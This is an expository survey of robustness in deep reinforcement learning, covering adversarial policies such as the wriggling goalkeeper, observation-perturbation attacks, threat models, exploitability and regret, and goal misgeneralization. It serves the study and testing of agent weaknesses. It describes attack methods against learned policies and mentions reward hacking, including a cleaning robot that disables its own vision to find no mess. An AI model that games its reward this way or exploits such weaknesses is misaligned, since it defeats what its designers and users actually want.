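# Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning: Adversarial Policies and Failures of Value Learning

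## Background: learned policies, learned rewards and why safety researchers test both

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Engineers use it when scoring a result is easier than specifying how to reach it, as in board games, robot control or the cooling of data centres. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its actions using a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Such agents have beaten the best human Go players, but they can also fail badly, and sometimes absurdly, in situations that training did not cover or against opponents that search for their weaknesses. A high score is also useful only if it measures something people want. Safety researchers therefore test both the agent's learned behaviour and the score it learned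 from.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is usually formalized as a Markov decision process. Gleave's doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), defines this as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution μ₀ over starting states, a transition distribution τ(s′ | s, a) for the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

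Take a small maze of 25 squares. The state is the square where the agent stands, and the actions are a step up, down, left or right. The transition distribution moves the agent one square, or leaves it in place if it walks into a wall. The reward function gives 1 for the step that reaches the exit, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of these rewards:

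G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Suppose one route reaches the exit in three steps and another in five. With γ = 0.9, the short route has a return of 0.9², or 0.81, and the long one has a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.66, so the agent does better by taking the short route. With γ = 1, both routes would have a return of 1, and the agent would gain nothing by finishing sooner.

A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. It is written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A table with 25 rows is enough to store a policy for the maze. A simulated humanoid robot's joints can take endlessly many positions, so a neural network represents the policy instead. The network takes the observation as a list of numbers, passes it through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training begins with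 random weights. The agent plays many runs, and after each batch the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to a high return more likely. Nobody writes the rule down, and it is hard to read off the finished weights.

A table has a blank row for a state the agent never visited, but a network produces an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in training. Nothing guarantees that the action makes sense. The training objective does little to help, because it is the expected return, averaged over starting states and chance events along the way. If an agent in the maze fails completely from one start in a thousand, its average return drops by at most a thousandth of the maximum. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the agent to correct the fault, and a tester who looks only at the average will probably miss it.

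### Self-play and distribution shift

In a two-player game the designer also needs an opponent. Self-play supplies one by training the agent against current or past copies of itself, so the opponent improves along with the agent. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) cites two notable successes of this method, AlphaGo, which beat world champions at Go, and OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play ideally ends at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. A policy that plays its part of such an equilibrium has zero exploitability, meaning that even the best possible opponent can't get more than the value of the game.

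Self-play only approximates that end point. In an interview with Filan (2020), Gleave traced the method back to fictitious play, a procedure from game theory in which each player keeps finding the best response to the other. In practice, self-play takes a short step towards a better response, updates the opponent, and takes another short step. The usual proofs that this converges also assume that the game is transitive, or nearly so, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard counterexample. In such games, an agent can learn to beat a recent copy of itself while getting worse against older ones, and training can cycle without converging.

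Copies also share weaknesses, and if neither player exploits one, training puts no pressure on either to correct it. Gleave and co-workers found some evidence of this in simulated robot games. When they froze a policy and kept training its self-play opponent against it, the opponent did not improve. Yet opponents that started from random weights learned to beat the same frozen policies. Gleave's interpretation fits both results: self-play had settled into a local equilibrium that was stable against small changes in strategy but vulnerable to a large one.

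The copies in self-play are a narrow sample of the opponents an agent might meet, so the agent can face distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) write that a system should often perform well under such a shift, and that when it performs badly there should be some sign of it, so that the system can act cautiously or ask a person. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings can fail on both counts, because it does poorly on noisy recordings and is often highly confident in its wrong answers.

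Driving shows how long the tail of unusual situations can be. In 1995 the RALPH vehicle steered itself for 96% of a trip of some 3,000 miles across the United States. Gleave contrasts this with 2022, when companies had only just begun limited commercial deployments after billions of dollars of investment. Good average performance came early and at low cost, but reliability in rare cases took most of the three decades.

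### Four kinds of failure

Suppose the maze agent does something bad once it has been trained and deployed. At least four different things might have gone wrong, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

An agent may fail in a new situation because it lacks the skill to act there. For example, if someone repaints the walls of a corridor to look like brick, the network's outputs may be useless, and the agent bumps along the corridor until time runs out. Most discussion of robustness to distribution shift concerns this kind of failure.

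An opponent can also exploit weaknesses in a learned policy. For example, a second agent in a maze, trained to make the first one fail, might learn that standing in a certain corner makes the first agent go in circles. The policy under attack, which is already trained and stays fixed, is called the victim. The attacker's policy is called an adversarial policy, and it works by acting in the shared environment, without directly altering the victim's inputs. In a simulated penalty shootout, Gleave and colleagues trained a goalkeeper that fell over and wriggled on the ground without trying to block the ball. The kicker, which was normally stable, failed to score and sometimes fell over as well.

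The kicker failed because of specific movements by the goalkeeper that only a search had found. Gleave told Filan that a goalkeeper moving at random looked much the same to a human eye but did not have the same effect. This is a good reason to distinguish exploitation from plain unfamiliarity, which would be another case of ordinary inability. But exploitation does not concern only security specialists, because a situation that an attacker can find on purpose can also arise by accident, and its existence shows how little the designers understood the policy they had tested.

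In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose the exit was in the top right corner of every training maze, and the designer now moves it to the middle. The agent navigates the corridors without a mistake, passes the exit, and stops in the top right corner. It is pursuing a proxy goal, "reach that corner", which called for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but calls for different behaviour here. The reward function was correct throughout. The problem would not show up even in a perfect training record, because both goals earn the same return when the exit never moves. An agent with a proxy goal can be very effective at the wrong thing, whereas one that cannot cope with the new situation often does little.

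The remaining failure is in the reward, which misstates what people want. If there is a vase in the short corridor, and the designer rewarded reaching the exit without thinking about vases, the best policy under that reward runs straight through the vase. Amodei and colleagues stress that a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. In their running example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds none. Wider training could in principle fix the other three failures, but here it only makes the policy break the vase more reliably.

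These categories are harder to tell apart in a real accident than in theory. In another of the 2016 paper's examples, the robot meets an office pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap. The network may have had no useful response to an animal, training may have left it with the proxy goal of scrubbing anything dirty, or the reward function may have counted dirt and left out the comfort of pets. All three explanations fit the same behaviour, so an investigator has to examine the policy and the reward separately and try situations in which the explanations predict different behaviour.

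### Where the research programme came from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did much to turn such worries into experiments. It argued that much of the public debate, with its talk of superintelligent machines, had been needlessly speculative, and proposed studying accidents in the machine learning of the day. It listed five problems: side effects, reward hacking (scoring highly in a way that defeats the purpose of the score), oversight that is impractical to give often, dangerous exploration, and distribution shift. The list covered both faulty objectives and faulty learning, under separate headings, but had no separate entry for goal misgeneralization.

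In August 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) reported that the center had a $5,555,550 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project and would focus on value alignment, which means training systems to understand what a person really wants. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's view that no one can write a reward function that includes and correctly weights every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what they all are.

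Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, sets out an alternative with three parts. The machine's objective is to help people realise the future they prefer, it is explicitly uncertain what those preferences are, and it treats human behaviour as evidence about them. CHAI formalises this mainly as the assistance game, in which the human and the machine share a reward function that only the human knows. Under some conditions, a machine that solves such a game lets people switch it off. Robustness was a smaller part of the centre's plans. The report lists "surprising fragility in deep RL systems" under other research outputs, as work that overlaps with the broader field's concerns.

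That finding came from Adam Gleave, who did his doctorate with Russell between 2017 and 2022. He first worked on value learning, which means inferring what people want from their choices, demonstrations or corrections. His curriculum vitae lists several early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from demonstrations to a reward function, and in 2019 he spent some months at DeepMind working on ways to evaluate learned rewards. He took up robustness because he was frustrated with how people tested agents. He told Filan that control theorists mostly prove that a system will work in a given setting, while reinforcement learning researchers had gone to the opposite extreme, training something and then checking whether it seemed to behave. He thought this looser approach had helped the field make progress but would not be good enough once real-world applications were near.

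His thesis combines the two interests by proposing two necessary conditions for trusting an agent that makes sequences of decisions: its objective must align with that of the person it serves, and it must pursue that objective reliably across a wide range of situations. Half of the thesis covers learned rewards, and half covers attacks on policies and defences against them. But many researchers work on robustness or alignment alone, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists them as separate problems, alongside monitoring and reducing hazards in deployment.

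Gleave continued both lines of research at FAR.AI, a non-profit he co-founded in 2022. It started in July, had 12 full-time staff by the end of 2023, and included the science of robustness among its focus areas (*What's New at FAR.AI*, 2023). Its research update reported value-learning algorithms that need less data and vulnerabilities in superhuman Go programs (FAR AI, 2023). According to FAR.AI's current profile of its chief executive, *Adam Gleave*, his work has since moved from value learning and robustness in deep reinforcement learning to detecting hidden or deceptive behaviour in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. His aim has changed less. He wants advanced systems to act verifiably on human preferences, "even in situations unanticipated by their designer", according to ARC Evals' profile, also titled *Adam Gleave*.

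That aim explains why safety researchers test both policies and rewards. An agent with an accurate reward and a brittle policy will fail when something unexpected happens, and an agent with a robust policy and a bad reward may be worse. Gleave (2023), in *AGI Safety*, a talk to other researchers, warned of a system that "will really reliably do the wrong thing". The two problems are also linked in training. When designers cannot write the reward function by hand, they often train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements, to stand in for it. The policy's learning algorithm then searches for behaviour that the model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. Slides by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues for a talk on *Adversarial Policies* describe an algorithm that optimises a reward model as an adversary of that model. On this view, a learned reward needs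 the same adversarial testing as a learned policy, because training puts it under attack from the start, even if no outsider tries to exploit it.

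## Choosing what the agent must withstand and how to measure failure

Every policy fails against an attacker who can do anything. If someone can replace a robot's whole camera feed, no amount of training will help, and the designers would learn nothing from testing against such an attack. So the tester first has to write down a threat model, which states what the attacker can see and change, and what resources they have. The tester also has to choose a measure of failure, because an agent that looks robust on one measure can do terribly on another.

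### Four threat models

Much of the literature studies an attacker who distorts what the agent observes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalised this by adding an adversary ν to the Markov decision process. When the true state is s, the agent sees ν(s) and draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the world moves on from s. The attacker must pick ν(s) from a set B(s) of permitted distortions. When the observation is a list of numbers, the usual choice is a box around the truth:

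B(s) = {x : |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every i}

Here ε is the attacker's budget. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall. Sensors make such errors without an attacker, so it is sensible to plan for the worst error within a sensor's tolerance. The model is less convincing for sabotage, because someone who can rewrite an agent's inputs at every step may well have easier ways to do harm.

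Even a small B(s) can change which policy is best. In a toy problem with three states, Zhang and colleagues let the adversary make states look like one another. The policy that was optimal without an attacker then earned no reward, while a policy that acted at random still earned some.

A second threat model leaves the observations alone and changes how the world responds. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, starts from a designer who has estimated the transition distribution τ from a limited record of past transitions. Instead of trusting one estimate, the designer specifies an uncertainty set U of plausible distributions and looks for the policy that solves

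max over π of min over τ in U of V(π, τ)

where V(π, τ) is the expected return of policy π when the world follows τ. The set might contain every τ whose probabilities lie within some distance of the estimates, with less slack where there are more data. This model fits a robot whose real mass or friction differs from the simulator's. The phrase "robust reinforcement learning" covers both this model and the one with distorted observations, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns readers not to confuse them.

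A threat model has to specify when the attacker moves as well as what it can change. In the basic robust model, an imagined adversary, often called Nature, picks τ once, before the run begins. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions, where one leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random every time, which guarantees a return of about 2.4 with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy with memory chooses at random once, sees which state follows, and chooses correctly from then on, which guarantees about 4.3. If Nature could swap the two actions at every step, memory would not raise the guaranteed return.

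Finding the worst τ can also be very hard, even when the policy is fixed. Grand-Clément adapts a proof that builds a robust problem from a map of one-way roads. The agent earns a reward only at its starting town, and Nature chooses the traffic to bring it back as rarely as possible. Nature can achieve a certain minimum return exactly when some route visits every town once and then comes home. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard, so computing the worst case can be just as hard. The problem becomes tractable under the rectangularity assumption, which is roughly that Nature chooses separately for each state.

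*UACER* (2025) tests its agent in the MuJoCo physics simulator across a range of masses and friction coefficients and reports the average return. It then freezes the agent and trains a dedicated adversary against it. The second test is needed because the average can hide a single setting in which the agent performs poorly.

In a two-player Markov game, the attacker is another agent acting in the same world. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, write the transition as P(s′ | s, a, w), where the agent picks a and the adversary picks w at the same time. Both see the true state, and the adversary tries to maximise the cost that the agent tries to minimise. Their w is a force on a pendulum that represents wind, contact or a shifted load. The adversary needs some restraint because it could otherwise raise the cost just by pushing harder. The same formalism describes a rival player, a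 pedestrian or another company's trading program. It is the most realistic model when other parties can act near the agent but can't tamper with its software, and it covers adversarial policies.

The last threat model, distribution shift, needs no attacker. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes each possible situation as a level θ, such as a maze layout. Training draws levels from a distribution Λ_train, and deployment draws them from another, Λ_deploy. The agent's expected return in deployment is the average of V(π; θ) over Λ_deploy, which the designer usually doesn't know. Almost every deployed system faces distribution shift, and it is the hardest of the four threat models to bound because a tester can only search the levels that someone thought to include.

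### What the attacker knows

A threat model also specifies the attacker's access to the victim. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can calculate how each input affects each output. A black-box attacker has neither, and must learn from the victim's behaviour or practise on a substitute. "Gray-box" covers anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights, or seeing the victim's action probabilities. Because the term is so loose, a tester should list what the attacker had.

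Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to attack finished policies with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Researchers already knew that image classifiers were vulnerable to these. Huang and colleagues borrowed a cheap method from that field, the fast gradient sign method, which adds to the input x the perturbation

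η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights (not a level), y is the action the policy currently prefers, and J is a loss that grows as the policy assigns less probability to y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. Every pixel then moves by ε in that direction.

"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" trained policies for four Atari games with three learning algorithms, kept up to three of the best policies for each combination, and averaged the scores over ten runs. Changing each pixel's brightness by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 (ε = 0.001) was often enough to cut the score by half or more. No human could see a change that small, and it disappears when the picture is stored in the usual 8-bit format. An ordinary image file therefore couldn't carry the attack, and the attacker would have to write directly into the network's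 input. A variant that concentrated the same total change in a few pixels did more damage. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy lost the point.

Huang and colleagues also tried the attack without the victim's weights. They trained their own policy on the same game, computed perturbations that fooled it, and applied them to the victim. In one version the attacker knew the victim's architecture and learning algorithm, which many would now call gray-box access, and in the other it knew neither. The attack weakened as the attacker knew less, but it still lowered the score significantly in most games. Keeping a policy's weights secret is therefore a limited defence if an attacker has access to the same game.

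### Weak attacks flatter the agent

The 2017 attack looks only at the present step. It makes the policy's favourite action less likely whether or not that action matters. A stronger attacker learns what matters by treating the victim as part of its own environment, taking the negative of the victim's reward as its own, and training by reinforcement learning. What a tester wants to know is the worst-case return, the lowest expected return that any permitted attacker can force on the policy:

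V_worst(π) = min over ν of V(π, ν)

With altered dynamics, the minimum is over τ in U instead. In practice, the tester can only report the lowest return found, so a less thorough search makes the agent look more robust than it is.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) show how much more robust it can make a policy look in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They took ordinary policies for four simulated robots and attacked their observations in several ways, using the same budget for every attack on a given robot. The table gives some of the average returns. The "action change" attack picks the distortion that most changes the policy's current action. The SA-RL attacker learns which false observation to show, while PA-AD learns which bad action to provoke and then computes a distortion that provokes it.

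| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Action change | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 1,763 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,507 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | 918 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | 1,768 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

A tester who tried only the first two attacks on Walker2d would have reported a loss of about 3% of the return, but PA-AD removed 93%. Testing with only one learned attacker is not enough either, because SA-RL did more damage to two of the robots and PA-AD did more to the other two.

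Learned attackers also have their own settings, such as learning rates, and the best settings depend on the victim. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, ran PA-AD with 432 settings against agents trained with six defences. The 5% of settings that did the most damage overlapped little from one defence to another. This is a serious problem for published comparisons, because if a researcher tunes the attacker on an old defence and then uses it on a new one, the new one may hold up only because the attacker is badly tuned for it.

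They respond by testing each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, where earlier work had typically used between 30 and 200. A random search over up to 56 settings took less compute but never found a stronger attack than the full grid, although it came closer as the number of settings grew. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a full sweep takes 1,382 CPU-hours for one defence in one environment, of which PA-AD alone accounts for 935. Comparing eight defences in one environment therefore takes about 11,000 CPU-hours, excluding the time to train the agents.

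The choice of summary statistic matters too. Andam and colleagues found that an agent with some catastrophic failures ranked above one with none on both mean and median return over all attackers. They recommend the minimum return, or the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst α of attackers (the worst 5%, say). The ranking can still depend on α. On Walker2d, their own method scored higher than an older method when α was 2% or less, but lower when α was larger. They also chose each defence's training settings using the same attacks they report results for, which probably makes all the scores a little optimistic.

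Reused code causes some of the trouble. Andam and colleagues report that new methods tend to build on the code of older ones, and that a mistake in one early implementation had spread to all the others. They released a library, advrl, that keeps each defence and each attack in a separate file and can run large sweeps of learned attackers. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) offers a broader but shallower benchmark, with six agents in a lunar-landing game and a driving simulator, and covers 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence over 115,200 episodes. All its attacks follow the network's gradient, as the 2017 one did, and none is learned, so a good score is weak evidence of robustness.

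RoAd-RL is more useful for showing how a robustness score can be misread. It divides the agent's return under attack by its normal return, so a score of 1 means the attack did no harm. One lunar-landing agent scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, probably because the attacks helped it. The agent had learned the game badly, and Mohan and colleagues think the perturbations acted as noise that occasionally improved its play. A driving agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every defence, but a policy that ignored its observations would do the same. A filter meant to detect attacks cut another driving agent's score from about 1.00 to about 0.15, far more than any of the attacks did. A tester should always check the unattacked return before interpreting the ratio.

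### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, there is a natural standard for how well a policy ought to do, which is the value of the game, v\*, the expected result when both sides play optimally. The exploitability of a policy π is its shortfall from that value against the best possible opponent:

exploitability(π) = v\* − min over π′ of v(π, π′)

where v(π, π′) is the expected payoff to π against π′. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, average this over the two seats, since a game may treat the players differently.

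In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the player ties half the games, wins a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0. The player also averages 0 against an opponent who picks all three with equal probability, so testing against only these two opponents would reveal no weakness. But an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, gaining an average of 0.25 per game. Always playing scissors would lose 0.25 per game, and any mixture earns a weighted average of the pure choices, so always playing paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

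Ordinary matches can mislead in the same way. Timbers and colleagues used a standard method to train an agent on Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, and played it against a nearly perfect opponent. The opponent won, but by only about 30% as much as a best response would have. An equilibrium player plays safe and doesn't look for weaknesses. For example, the random rock-paper-scissors player has zero exploitability, but on average it only ties with someone who always plays rock.

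In small games, a computer can find the best response by searching the whole game tree. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ decision points, too many to search. But once the victim's policy is fixed, it is part of the environment, so a tester can train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent to beat it. The trained adversary's average gain is a lower bound on exploitability, because the formula takes the minimum over all opponents, and the best of them gains at least as much as the trained one. If the adversary in the example had learned to play paper 60% of the time and rock 40%, it would gain 0.15 per game, and the tester would underestimate the weakness by 0.10.

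How far the bound falls below the true exploitability depends on the attacker. Timbers and colleagues tested their attacker on simple strategies for two-player Texas hold'em whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. It combines tree search with a learned network and has gray-box access, meaning it can look up the victim's action probabilities while it searches. Against a player who acts at random, it found 99% of the true exploitability, and an older poker-specific method found 65%. Against a player who always calls, it found 69%, and the older method found 99%. As with SA-RL and PA-AD, neither method was consistently stronger.

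A failed attack is even harder to interpret. An attacker trained with the same method learned to beat a chess agent taken from an early stage of its training, but not the same agent after at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the attacker never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from. The chess agent was still beatable, since it couldn't defeat the chess program Stockfish above level five. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the tester can show that the attacker would have found a weakness if there were one.

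In games like chess, where the result is a win, a loss or a draw and there is no hidden information, exploitability also fails to distinguish a strong program that loses to one very clever line of play from a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training the attacker needs before it starts to win. This seems to me to match what people usually care about, because a weakness that takes a day on 68 specialised chips to find is a different risk from one that a beginner would find by chance.

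### Regret

Worst-case return works badly when some environments are harder than others. Consider the maze agent again, with γ = 0.9 as before. Regret compares the agent's expected return in each level with the best that any policy could get there:

Regret(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Suppose a tester tries the agent in three mazes.

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
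|---|---|---|---|
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exit 21 steps away | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Exit 3 steps away, agent takes 15 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.58 |

The agent gets its lowest return in the walled-off maze and its highest in the short one, but the short maze is the only one where it did anything wrong. No agent could have escaped the walled-off maze, and this agent solved the second maze perfectly. Measuring regret instead of return therefore identifies the short maze as the agent's failure.

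Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) argue in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adversary that designs environments should maximise the agent's regret rather than minimise its return. An adversary that minimises return can wall off a maze's exit, and the agent learns nothing from failing. An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by doing this, because the best possible return also falls to zero. It has to build mazes that can be solved but that the agent fails to solve, which makes regret useful for training as well as testing.

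The tester rarely knows the best possible return. Dennis and colleagues instead train a second agent in the same environments and subtract the first agent's return from the second's to estimate how far the first falls short. If the second agent also plays badly, this estimate will usually be too low, just as testing against a weak adversary underestimates exploitability.

Regret can also be high when the agent has done nothing wrong but can't see everything, as *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out. For example, the exit might be just out of view at a junction, on the left in some mazes and on the right in others. In each maze some policy turns the correct way at once, so the best possible return is high, but an agent that can't tell the mazes apart has to guess. A tester who searches for high regret will keep choosing these mazes, even though no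 amount of training would help.

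## Training an opponent against a fixed policy

A weak opponent can understate how exploitable a policy is, so testers need a reliable way to train strong ones. Most later work builds on a method that Gleave and colleagues published in 2020 and used to train the wriggling goalkeeper. The method requires no access to the victim's network, and one attack takes about eight hours on four processor cores.

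### Turning two players into one

Let τ(s′ | s, a, b) be the transition distribution of a two-player Markov game, where a is the adversary's action and b is the victim's. Learning to play such a game is normally awkward because the other player may be learning too. But a frozen victim draws b from a policy π_v(b | s) that never changes, so the attacker can fold it into the transition and reward functions:

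τ_adv(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of π_v(b | s) · τ(s′ | s, a, b)

R_adv(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, b, s′), with b drawn from π_v(b | s)

Here R is the adversary's reward in the original game. The remaining problem is an ordinary single-agent Markov decision process, to which any reinforcement learning algorithm can be applied.

For example, if a rock-paper-scissors player favours rock and never changes strategy, a learner that tries each option often enough will settle on paper.

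The attacker can't write down τ_adv because it doesn't know the victim's action probabilities, but reinforcement learning needs only samples from τ_adv. Gleave and colleagues let the attacker play unlimited games against the victim without seeing the victim's weights or activations, and each step of a game provides one sample.

The reduction depends on the victim staying the same. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) gives the example of a victim that always plays rock during the attacker's training and then switches to scissors. An adversary that learned to play paper goes from winning every game to losing every game. Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that engineers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

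### The training run

The victims were policies that OpenAI researchers had trained and released for a set of games in the MuJoCo simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker to a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids try to knock each other over in a ring, and Sumo Ants is the same game with four-legged "ants". Each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. An adversary that never touches the victim therefore has to influence it mainly through the positions of the adversary's own joints.

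The adversary starts with random weights and learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It gets a reward only when a game ends, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie, and none for standing up, approaching the victim or blocking.

Training starts with a batch of 16,384 steps of play, spread over eight simulations running side by side. For each action in the batch, PPO estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the rest of the game went than the adversary could expect from that state. It then adjusts the network's weights to raise the average of

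min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action turned out well, the formula favours making it up to 20% more likely and gives no credit for going further. This stops one lucky game from changing the whole policy. The adversary then plays a fresh batch with its new weights, and the cycle repeats about 1,200 times, for a total of 20 million steps.

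The victims had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million steps, so the adversary needed less than 3% as many. Gleave told Filan that he had expected the attack to fail, because an opponent that started with random behaviour would have to face a very good victim immediately, with no easier tasks to learn from first. His co-author Michael Dennis kept trying until the attack worked.

### What the adversaries did

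In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never stands up. It crumples to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of 1,000 games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker, which OpenAI had trained alongside the runner.

In Sumo Humans, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, fewer than normal opponents won. The adversary did badly in Sumo Ants.

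In both games where the adversary collapses, it wins by default if the victim malfunctions, because a blocker wins unless the runner gets past and a goalkeeper wins unless the kicker scores. Gleave told Filan that the team had tried an adversarial kicker early on but focused on goalkeepers because they worked slightly better. He suspects that an adversarial kicker exists but is harder to train, because it would have to disable the goalkeeper and then get up and score.

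### What the diagnostic tests rule out

An 86% win rate alone doesn't show that the adversary confuses the runner. The runner might fail against anything strange, or the adversary might be blocking its path.

To test the first explanation, Gleave and colleagues used one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. Both behaved unlike a normal opponent but won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so unusual behavior alone can't explain the 86% win rate. The shootout results are less impressive, because the kickers often failed to score even against random and motionless goalkeepers, which won between 30% and 50% of those games.

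A random control is just as important in team games. If an attacker takes over one member of a cooperating team and the team fails, it may have failed because it lost a teammate, not because the other members were confused. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises this problem about an earlier attack, and reports that making one team member act at random could alone raise the failure rate severely.

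Gleave and colleagues blindfolded the runner to test whether the blocker was physically in its way. They left the runner's network unchanged but fed it fixed values, typical of the start of a game, in place of the blocker's joint positions. The table gives the blocker's win rate in each case.

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the blindfolded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
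| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The blindfolded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. A blindfold wouldn't help a runner whose path was blocked, so the adversary must win through what the runner observes. The top row shows that the blindfold does hurt the runner against an opponent that tries to block.

In the third test, Gleave and colleagues recorded the activations of the victim's network, the numbers that its layers compute, over 20,000 steps against a normal opponent. They then fitted a density model, a mixture of 20 bell curves in 128 dimensions, to estimate how likely any new set of activations is. Against other normal opponents, the victim's activations were usually almost as likely under this model as held-out data from the first opponent, though Sumo Humans was an exception. The victim's activations against the adversary were the least likely of all.

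This shows that the network doesn't handle the adversary like any other opponent. It doesn't explain why the runner falls, because the random opponent produced activations only slightly more likely than the adversary's and almost never wins. Gleave's guess about the shootout, which he gave to Filan, is that the kicker learned in training to adjust its step to the way the goalkeeper faced, because this may have predicted which way the goalkeeper would dive. An adversary can push that cue far beyond its usual range, and the kicker may then adjust so much that it loses its balance. None of the tests checks this directly.

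The last comparison was between humanoid and ant bodies. Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what the victim observes. The victim's observation includes 24 numbers for a humanoid opponent's joint positions and 15 for an ant's, and the adversary did much worse in Sumo Ants. But ants also have four legs and a low centre of mass, so they can stay upright by applying a constant force to their joints, whereas a humanoid has to keep balancing. Either difference could explain the result. Filan suggested pitting an adversarial ant against a humanoid victim, which would help separate the two explanations. Gleave liked the idea, but OpenAI had not trained any victims for such a match.

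### Policies that have no ranking

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary beats the normal runner in 86% of games, the normal runner beats the normal blocker in 53%, the normal blocker beats the blindfolded runner in 78%, and the blindfolded runner beats the adversary in 99%. These results are non-transitive, since no ranking by strength fits all four. This is surprising because professionals reliably beat amateurs in football and sumo, which makes such games seem transitive. Gleave and colleagues therefore urge caution with self-play even in games that seem transitive.

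Whether a loop appears depends on the policies as well as the game. In Gleave's thought experiment, someone modifies an optimal player to resign whenever it recognises one particular weak opponent. That opponent now beats a nearly optimal player but still loses to every other good player. Nobody adds such a rule in self-play, but training may still produce a policy that does about as badly against a small set of opponents.

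Gleave knew of no good measure of how non-transitive a game is. A tester can look for non-transitivity by training several policies from different random starting weights and playing them against one another. A loop, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, is a warning sign. Finding no loops is only weak evidence that the game is transitive, because these policies cover only a small part of what an opponent might do.

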